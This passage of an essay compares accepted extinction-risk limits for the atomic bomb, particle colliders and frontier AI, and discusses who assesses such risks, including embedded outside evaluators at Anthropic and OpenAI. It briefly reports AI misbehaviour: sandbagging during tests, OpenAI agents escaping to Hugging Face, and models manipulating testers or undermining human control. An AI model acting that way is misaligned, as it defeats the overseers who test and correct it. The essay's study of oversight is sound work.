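Kent accepts that his limits might delay or prevent some experiments, but he does not want to abandon the limits before anyone has tried to meet them. He thinks that more theoretical work, and perhaps some cautious early runs, could have greatly reduced the bounds for RHIC. If a strict policy then proved unworkable, people could reconsider it. This is reasonable as advice to physicists, though it amounts to treating 10⁻¹⁵ as a target rather than a requirement for every experiment.

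Yudkowsky does not settle the matter either. He imagines every possible universe, including some in which an innocent experiment would destroy the world, and asks whether species that ban new physics survive longer on average than species that don't. His later call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI is consistent with leaving that question open, because he thinks there are specific reasons to expect AI to kill everyone.

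### Aaronson's Faust parameter

A risk limit that ignores benefits will always seem too strict to someone who expects large benefits. Kent partly concedes this, acknowledging that RHIC might have led to a discovery that saved many lives, and that the chance of this was not necessarily small compared with 10⁻¹⁵. He insists only that benefits can make a risk worth taking but cannot make it negligible.

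The colliders offered knowledge, and the builders of the bomb hoped to win a war. AI companies promise cures and wealth, but the best-known personal limit on AI risk is for risk taken in exchange for knowledge. In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, such as the true theory of quantum gravity and the nature of consciousness. He wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%. He was working on AI safety at OpenAI at the time.

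His main reason was curiosity. He also worried that too much caution could do harm, and gave the example of the campaigners who opposed nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s. He wrote that they were certain they were saving the world, but they made it burn more fossil fuel and so helped cause climate change.

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, published the following month, Aaronson explained that the 2% was the risk he would tolerate, though some readers had taken it as his estimate of the danger. His estimate of the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction was also about 2%. He thought AI was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity. He had already put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century, from causes such as nuclear war and climate change, far above 2%.

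This second argument is stronger than the first. If AI prevents at least as many extinctions as it causes, on average, then building it does not make extinction more likely. But the argument depends on an estimate of the lives AI would save, and Aaronson's is as much a guess as his estimate of the danger. Häggström conflates the two arguments by writing that Aaronson would accept a 2% risk because AI might rescue us from other threats. Aaronson originally said he would accept that risk for answers alone, and many people who would accept some risk for a cure for cancer would accept none to learn what came before the Big Bang.

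AI Impacts calculates that a 2% chance of extinction means about 160 million expected deaths, roughly four times the population of Canada. The table shows expected deaths for the other limits, calculated the same way, assuming 8 billion people and ignoring future generations.

| Standard | Risk of extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation rules, counting future generations | 10⁻²² per year | 8 × 10⁻¹³ per year |
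| Radiation rules, counting people now alive | 10⁻¹⁵ per year | 0.000008 per year |
| Asteroid test | 10⁻⁹ per year | 8 per year |
| RHIC bound described as "safe and stringent" | 2 × 10⁻⁸ over ten years | 160 |
| Compton's limit | 3 × 10⁻⁶ for one bomb | 24,000 |
| Faust parameter | 2% once | 160 million |

### How much risk is wealth worth?

The economist Charles Jones has tried to work out the exchange rate. In the model in Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*, running a powerful AI for another year raises everyone's consumption by a percentage g and has a probability δ of ending the world. To compare the two, Jones needs the value of a year of life, v, measured in years of consumption. In the United States v is about 6, because economists typically value a year of life at around $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as

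δ × v < g

If AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, the highest acceptable risk of extinction is 10% divided by v, the value of life. With v at 6, that is about 1.7% per year. If the risk is 2% per year, people should switch the AI off immediately. If it is 1%, they should use the AI only until v reaches 10, because life becomes more valuable as people get richer, and at that point the highest acceptable risk has fallen to 1%.

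How long this takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones first assumes that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being (log utility). Consumption then has to rise 55-fold before v reaches 10. This takes 40 years, and the total risk of extinction over that time is about one in three.

Economists often assume that extra consumption loses its value faster than log utility implies, which means a coefficient of risk aversion above 1. With a coefficient of 2, v reaches 10 after consumption has risen by only 57%, which takes four and a half years and carries a total risk of 4%. With a coefficient of 3, the total risk is about 2%. Any coefficient above 1 also puts an upper limit on well-being, so even infinite consumption would justify only a little more risk.

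Jones says the 1% and 2% rates are "completely made up" and that the model is meant to show which assumptions matter. Hubinger's estimate happens to be close to the lower rate. But if AI raised growth to 3% a year instead of 10%, the highest acceptable risk would be 0.5% a year, and Hubinger's estimate would be twice that limit. The simple model also assumes consumption would never grow again without AI, which exaggerates what people would lose by stopping AI.

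Counting future generations makes Kent's limit ten million times stricter but doesn't change Jones's result. In Jones's model, if the world survives, a population of constant size continues forever and everyone in it enjoys the higher consumption. Adding more people therefore increases the gain and the loss in the same proportion. Kent's calculation leaves out benefits, so adding more people increases only the loss.

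Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a more cautious conclusion. They ask what a benevolent planner would do if AI might take over the economy and then either make people extremely rich or wipe them out. With realistic risk aversion, the planner would pay a great deal to reduce the danger, and might prefer not to build such an AI at all if some danger remained. That preference could reverse only if well-being kept rising without limit as people grew richer, and even then the planner would spend heavily on safety.

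### How much risk is a longer life worth?

Jones found an exception for AI that helps people live longer. The benefit and the potential loss are then both years of life, and the benefit does not shrink as people get richer, so a large risk of extinction might be acceptable.

Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work helped make human extinction a subject of academic study, bases his argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) on this kind of benefit. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine improves enormously.

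Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence went well, it could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and at that death rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the cutoff would be 33%.

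Bostrom does not recommend accepting a 97% risk. He considers only the interests of people now alive, leaves future generations for later work, and says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But even if we consider only people now alive, average life expectancy can't be the only thing that matters. The same calculation would justify a treatment that was certain to kill 97% of humanity and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years, because average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, yet hardly anyone would administer that treatment.

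In the reply *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström mainly objects that Bostrom leaves out future people, ignores what most people want, and says nothing about asking for their consent. Häggström suspects that an average person, asked what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would find the question absurd rather than answer 95%, or even 1%. That may be a guess about opinion, but it exposes a weakness in the comparison with surgery, because an AI company would be risking everyone's life, while a patient chooses to risk only their own.

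The people who decide whether to deploy AGI may also have unusual reasons to accept the risk. Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) argues that a risk of a few percent can be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to accept even higher risks.

### Waiting as a third option

The 97% figure comes from comparing launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Most of Bostrom's paper is about how long to wait, since launching can be delayed, just as a patient can often postpone an operation until surgeons get better at it. In his basic model, waiting is worthwhile as long as the reduction in AI risk outweighs the deaths that occur in the meantime.

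Suppose safety research reduces the remaining risk by 10% each year. If the risk starts at 50%, the best delay is a little over nine years. If it starts at 20%, the best delay is about eight months. If it starts at 10%, launching immediately is best under the formula, because a year of waiting would reduce the risk by only one percentage point, while about 2.5% of people in the model would die during that year.

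Bostrom's death rate is too high. He gives everyone the same 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, to match an average of 40 years left to live, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the world's population per year. If we use 0.8% in his formula and still start with a 10% risk, the best delay is a little over four years.

Bostrom acknowledges that the best length of delay also differs from person to person. Someone who is dying may have no time to wait. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in the next year, so a year's delay that reduced the risk from AI by one percentage point would be well worth accepting. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off favors an earlier launch, because old, sick or poor people have less to lose and less time left.

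Counting future generations strengthens the case for a longer delay. If humanity could last another billion years, waiting a century would use up one ten-millionth of that time. The delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than about 1 in 10 million, provided that waiting did not add as much risk from other causes. Bostrom argued similarly in 2003 that even very long delays could be right if they made extinction less likely.

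Adding a pause option to Jones's model has a less dramatic effect. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended the model to include pauses. After correcting a coding error in 2025, Houlden found that pausing was the best choice in some cases.

Bostrom advises developing the technology quickly, then pausing for perhaps a few months or years before putting it to full use, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He expects safety research to go fastest during this pause, because researchers will have the real system to study. He warns that an earlier or badly designed pause could backfire, for example by moving the work to less careful countries or into secret military programs.

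The advice assumes that a finished superintelligence would be safe to keep and study. Häggström's objection that testing a model already means running it applies much more strongly here, because a system that can manipulate its testers may do harm before anyone decides to release it.

### One release or many

Any limit must also specify whether it applies to each AI model or to all of them together. Aaronson's 2% was the risk he would accept in a single bargain, but Häggström points out that if that risk is acceptable for one model, a company would presumably apply the same limit to its next model, and its competitors would apply it to theirs. If the risks are independent, 35 releases at 2% each would make catastrophe more likely than not, and 100 would raise the chance to 87%. To keep the total risk from 35 releases within 2%, each release would need a risk below about 1 in 1,700.

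Under Kent's looser limit, risk accumulates much more slowly with repetition. An activity with a risk of 10⁻¹⁵ per year could continue for the billion years the Earth has left, and the total risk would be one in a million, a third of what Compton would accept for one bomb.

### Limits set by AI companies

No leading AI developer's published safety policy appears to state a probability of extinction that the company would tolerate. The policies base their limits on what a model can do. Häggström describes the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2023, which covered four dangerous abilities: hacking, helping with weapons of mass destruction, persuading people, and acting independently. Testers rated a model low, medium, high or critical on each, and its highest rating determined whether the company could release it. Anthropic and Google have similar frameworks.

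A limit on abilities is easier to check than a limit on the probability of extinction, because testers can at least try to measure whether a model can break into a computer. But a limit on abilities doesn't specify how much danger the company accepts. Two companies could both release "high" models and refuse to release "critical" ones, even if one thought a "high" model had a 1 in a million chance of causing a catastrophe and the other thought the chance was 1 in 100.

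AI companies could also agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could change over time. This would go further than a policy one company writes for itself, and it would allow for waiting. But the limits would again apply to ability, and the companies would still have to decide what chance of failure was low enough for safeguards to count as adequate.

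## Who assessed the risk and who decided

The people who judge whether a project's risk is small enough have usually wanted the project to go ahead. The bomb's designers calculated whether it would ignite the atmosphere, physicists reviewed the safety of colliders, and AI companies test their own models. Some writers think we can learn more from the precedents about having a project's supporters judge its risks than about estimating probabilities.

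| | Atomic bomb | Colliders | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who raised the worry | Teller, one of the designers | Members of the public and a few physicists | Outside critics and many developers |
| Who checked it | Other designers, and Teller himself | Physicists chosen by the laboratories | Mostly the developers, joined in late 2026 by outside evaluators |
| What they stood to gain | A weapon in wartime | Discoveries, and a future for their field | Money, prestige and a lead over rivals |
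| Who knew | A small circle sworn to secrecy | Anyone who read the reviews | Everyone knows of the worry, but few see the evidence |
| Who could say no | The project's leaders and the president | The US government for RHIC, CERN's Council for the LHC | The companies, and governments if they pass laws |

### A secret among physicists

Bethe told Horgan that Teller raised the possibility of atmospheric ignition at Berkeley, in a group of perhaps eight physicists. According to Nautilus, when Oppenheimer took the news to Compton, the two drove to a lake to talk in secret. The physicists who then studied the problem were also designing the bomb. They had a strong reason to get the answer right, since a mistake would have killed them too, but the same was true of the collider physicists and is true of AI developers.

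It isn't clear who could have stopped the test. Compton talked as though he could have, and he probably had enough influence in 1942, when he was in charge of the work. By July 1945 the Army ran the project under General Groves, and Compton would have had to persuade him.

Groves and James Conant both knew about the fear of ignition by the time of the test. It is less certain that anyone told President Roosevelt or President Truman. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* that there was no evidence that the scientists ever raised it with the country's civilian leaders. People may have discussed it without writing anything down. But if Ellsberg is right and Speer's memoirs are accurate, Hitler heard about the danger while Roosevelt and Truman did not.

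A president could have decided how much doubt to accept about Bethe's calculation, even though he could not have checked it. Physicists have no special expertise in making that decision.

In early 1946, the US was preparing to explode atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll, one of them under water. Percy Bridgman, a physicist outside the project who won a Nobel Prize later that year for his work on high pressures, objected to the project's way of deciding. He warned Bethe that the underwater explosion might start a fusion reaction in the sea. Bridgman admitted that he knew little nuclear physics. But he thought that nobody had enough imagination to foresee what would happen in such unfamiliar conditions, and that the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak" to an outsider.

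He worried mainly about the effect on science. If physicists seemed careless, and the public later learned they had relied on a flimsy argument, people might turn against science in general and suppress its freedom.

Los Alamos forwarded Bridgman's letter to Groves on 13 March 1946. Two days later, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published Bethe's article on the subject, though it must have been in preparation already. The letter may have prompted LA-602, which considers steam rising from the ocean. If so, the answer came after the underwater test of 25 July, because LA-602 is dated 14 August.

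### Reviews ordered by the laboratories

The argument about RHIC was public from the start. In July 1999 *Scientific American* printed a letter from a reader, Walter Wagner, who asked whether the machine might create black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek dismissed that in a reply but mentioned strangelets. After newspapers picked up the story, Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked four physicists to review the danger. They included Wilczek, reportedly as a joking penance for starting the controversy, and Wit Busza, who led one of the experiments at RHIC.

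Kent understood that the US government had authorized RHIC partly on the basis of the first version of Busza and colleagues' paper, which included the "comfortable margin of error" wording they later withdrew. As far as he knew, Brookhaven neither asked the government to reconsider on the corrected case nor told the press that the case had changed. In April 2003 its website still directed readers to the original version. Busza and colleagues had good theoretical arguments left, so the government might well have approved RHIC again if asked.

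CERN's Council, where each of the 20 countries that were then members had one vote, had the power to refuse the LHC. Johnson notes in *The Black Hole Case* (2009) that the Council could take most decisions by simple majority. This gave the LHC a political basis that the Trinity test lacked, although most of the people a black hole would have killed lived in countries without a vote.

### A case that no court would hear

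In August 2008 the European Court of Human Rights refused a request by opponents of the LHC for an emergency order against the collider. Wagner and a fellow opponent, Luis Sancho, sued the US Department of Energy in Hawaii because the United States had helped to pay for the machine. The judge dismissed the case that September for lack of jurisdiction, because the environmental law they relied on did not apply to a project with such a small American share of the cost. They could not easily sue CERN itself because it has legal immunity in its host countries, France and Switzerland.

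So no judge ruled on whether the LHC was safe. Johnson, a law professor, asked what a judge should do if such a case ever got that far. He argued that any expert the judge might consult would have a personal stake, either in a scientific career or in not falling into a black hole. By CERN's own count, half the world's particle physicists used its facilities.

Weighing costs and benefits doesn't solve the judge's problem either. Under one formula that American judges have used, a court should order a temporary halt if

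P × H₁ > (1 − P) × H₂

P is the probability that the plaintiffs are right, H₁ is the harm to them if the court wrongly let the project continue, and H₂ is the harm to the defendant if the court wrongly stopped it. If the loss of the planet counts as infinite, the plaintiffs win however small P is. But according to MIT Technology Review's *The Case of the Collider and the Great Black Hole*, Johnson points out that American tort law does not treat death itself as an injury it can compensate. On that view, a disaster that killed everyone quickly would count as no harm, and the plaintiffs would always lose.

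A judge could choose a finite value instead. At $7 million a life, a figure in the range that US agencies used at the time, 6.7 billion lives come to about $47 quadrillion. A 2 in 100 million chance of losing them would be an expected loss of roughly $940 million, about CERN's budget for 2008. This answer looks sensible, but it depends entirely on P, which the judge has no way to assess.

Johnson therefore suggests that judges examine the reliability of the people making the safety argument. He proposes four lines of inquiry:

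1. The theory behind the assurances might be defective. CERN's safety arguments had changed several times in about ten years.
2. The scientists might have made mistakes, as the designers of Castle Bravo did.
3. They might have fallen into groupthink. The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* found that NASA's managers had concentrated on information that supported the result they wanted.
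4. They might be biased. The 2008 review of the LHC came from a panel of five CERN employees, by Johnson's count, who relied on work by another scientist about to visit CERN and by one of its employees.

Johnson says it would be a scandal "of epic proportions" if a drug company tried to sell a drug based on a review like CERN's. This is a little unfair, because drug companies do test their own drugs. Patients are safer because a regulator then examines the results and can refuse approval. CERN had part of this arrangement, since its Scientific Policy Committee, which includes outside scientists, endorsed the 2008 review. But the committee only advises the Council, whose members had already spent billions on the machine.

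A judge can use the four inquiries to decide how suspicious to be, but not to estimate how likely the disaster is. Most safety reviews would look somewhat biased, because the people who understand a machine well enough to review it tend to be the people who want to use it. A judge who stopped every project with a biased review would stop many harmless ones. Johnson was not afraid of the LHC and did not say how a case against it should end. He wanted courts to be ready for the next such case, and he listed "artificially intelligent machines" among the things that might lead to one.

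### Whether secrecy makes scientists more honest

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the problem with the RHIC review was that the public was going to read it. In his June 2008 blog post "LA-602 vs. RHIC Review", he considered the review a work of public relations. He argued that Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were curious about whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere and wrote LA-602 for other scientists, so they could end by admitting what they had not ruled out.

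Yudkowsky thought this happened because scientists could no longer admit any uncertain danger in public, not because of the physicists' characters. In his view, merely asking the question threatened the funding of their whole field, and once they were debating whether the knowledge was worth the risk, they had lost. He thought a fair assessment would be possible only if the whole project was classified, the report was for scientists alone, and the public had to wait fifty years to see it.

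He was right about the difference in tone, though how candid LA-602 sounds depends partly on who is quoting it. Yudkowsky quotes it as leaving a "distinct possibility" of some other kind of burning, while Kent quotes the same passage as "distant probability". Kent, too, warned that people might see safety arguments like those for RHIC as public relations exercises, "intended to support a prejudged conclusion".

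Readers of the post questioned whether secrecy explained the candor of LA-602. One pointed out that Teller and his colleagues could safely mention remaining risks because the government was going to fund nuclear weapons anyway, while the RHIC reviewers had no such assurance. If so, scientists with secure funding might be just as candid in public. Another reader thought it lucky that LA-602 was written by people who were not committed to making the tests go ahead. That is too generous to Teller, who badly wanted to build a hydrogen bomb.

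Other readers asked what use a secret assessment would be. It might be unbiased, but society can't decide which risks to take without seeing it. Voters would also have to pay for research without being told its dangers, which they seem less likely to accept than an openly stated risk. One reader compared the reviewers to dentists and car mechanics, who tell us what needs fixing and then charge us to fix it. We deal with that conflict of interest without secrecy, for example by getting a second opinion.

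Yudkowsky was describing the conditions for an honest assessment more than proposing a policy. In the comments, he added that atmospheric ignition and the RHIC scenarios deserved a careful analysis "just to be sure", but not a ban. He complained that opponents of technology used such analyses to demand bans, which discouraged scientists from doing them.

Two documents are too few to show the effect of secrecy, especially when they differ in so many other ways. The Manhattan Project's official history was also secret, but it was less guarded than the report by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller. It stated that "science and common sense" ruled out igniting the atmosphere, though it allowed that a "philosophic possibility" of destroying the Earth remained.

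Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes, which Yudkowsky's conditions would prevent. Kent could criticize the RHIC review because he could read it, and Busza and colleagues corrected it within months. LA-602 stayed secret for more than 26 years. If it had contained a similar mistake, only someone with a security clearance could have found it during that time.

### Limits agreed in advance

Kent wanted a more open process, in which people agreed on acceptable limits on risk before anyone proposed a particular experiment, then studied whether the experiment could meet them well before it was due to start. Experts with no stake in the experiment should take part in both debates. He objected that laboratories had let the scientists they chose to consult set the limit by their own personal standards. Those scientists might be sincere, but they were not experts in risk and did not represent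 the public.

A limit on acceptable risk should be set before the risk is calculated, because people who already know the result may be tempted to choose a limit that it satisfies. Busza and colleagues calculated their bounds first and then called them comfortable. If someone had set a limit of one in a billion beforehand, two of the three bounds would not have met it, and the laboratory would have had to rely openly on the theoretical arguments.

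Almost anyone who understands strangelets has some connection with a collider, which is Johnson's difficulty with expert witnesses. This is at most a partial objection to Kent, because only the estimate of the danger has to come from particle physicists. Risk analysts and representatives of the public can set the limit without knowing what a strangelet is. Kent did not expect them all to agree. He wanted a range of carefully argued opinions to exist before the next dispute, and thought policy should follow the majority's view.

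Funding from an interested party doesn't always determine what a reviewer says. Kent thanked CERN for financial support in a paper where he called the risk discussion in the first RHIC review "gravely flawed" and ridiculed a remark by the head of CERN's panel.

### Evaluators inside the AI companies

AI developers have mostly tested their own models and decided for themselves which results would be bad enough to prevent a release. They can also leave some abilities out of their tests. Häggström notes that a 2025 update of OpenAI's safety framework listed sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms during testing, among the abilities that the company was studying but not yet testing for.

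Outsiders did some testing, but until recently they often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing so late could not have caught problems like the escape of OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and much of the risk depends on how well the company monitors the model. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, would benefit from more demand for outside testing, but its argument doesn't depend on that interest.

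In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models. Anthropic began doing this the next month with six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. The company wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

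Under the announced terms, Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can remove information in narrow categories defined in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it might help other developers move faster. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, which is much broader than the categories in its October announcement. METR disclosed all this and listed, as far as it could, what was missing.

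This falls between LA-602 and the RHIC review. The evaluators can see secret evidence, and the public gets their conclusions within weeks instead of decades. But an outsider can't repeat their reasoning the way Kent could repeat the RHIC calculations, so readers have to trust METR.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR acknowledged that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shared a building with some of those employees. Gyges says METR would probably have to withdraw over conflicts of interest if it were bound by the rules for accountants. Gyges also considers METR too small for the task and points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has granted.

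The last objection is the most serious. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments place inside large banks. A bank can't remove its supervisors, and their agency can order it to change its practices. METR can embarrass Anthropic but can't stop a release. The objection about social ties applies to nearly anyone qualified to assess the risk, as it did to particle physicists. METR's candor about the redactions suggests that its ties haven't silenced it.

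OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. They publish their own findings, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. OpenAI also set out rules for resolving disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest.

Transluce's and Apollo Research's assignments at OpenAI are narrower than METR's at Anthropic. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a plan to spend six weeks at OpenAI's offices studying how well the company's own tests detect behavior such as deception and manipulation. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working there for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine human control during training or when OpenAI uses them internally. Apollo Research secured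 the right to publicly explain the limits on its work, so that readers don't mistake a narrow check for a full one.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access and that OpenAI's pilot program appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but welcomes the choice of assessors because nobody was forcing OpenAI to admit them. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge of 12 September.

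Anthropic also signed the accord, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. But an auditor needs a standard to judge a company by, and Kent would want people to agree on one before the audits begin.

### Permission from everyone

Even an independent auditor could not give permission on behalf of the people at risk. Häggström at first finds it plausible that Altman should get his informed consent before risking his life, as a surgeon should. But he doubts that this rule can work for projects that affect everyone. If each person had a veto, someone would always use it, and technological progress would stop. If a project could go ahead over some people's objections, those people could not opt out, and the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that we should not call that informed consent.

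Häggström concludes that AI companies need the population's collective, democratic consent. He adds that they would need it even if extinction were not a danger, because success would also disrupt every part of the labor market and transform society. He thinks such consent requires elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters are well informed about it. He wrote in August 2025 that "we have none of this".

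Hardly any technology has met that standard. No country held a referendum on the LHC, and few people think CERN wronged them by switching it on. This is probably because the collider put nobody in real danger, and people don't need our permission for things that don't endanger us. How much consent an AI company needs therefore depends partly on how large the risk is, so the companies can't settle how much they need by relying on their own assessment of that risk.

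It is also unclear whose votes would count. Most of the leading companies are American, but Americans are only about 4% of the people who would die if AI killed everyone. An international body with one vote per country, like CERN's Council, would come closer to what Häggström wants, though some of its members would be unelected governments.

Voters would also need to know what they were agreeing to, and they can't see the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.
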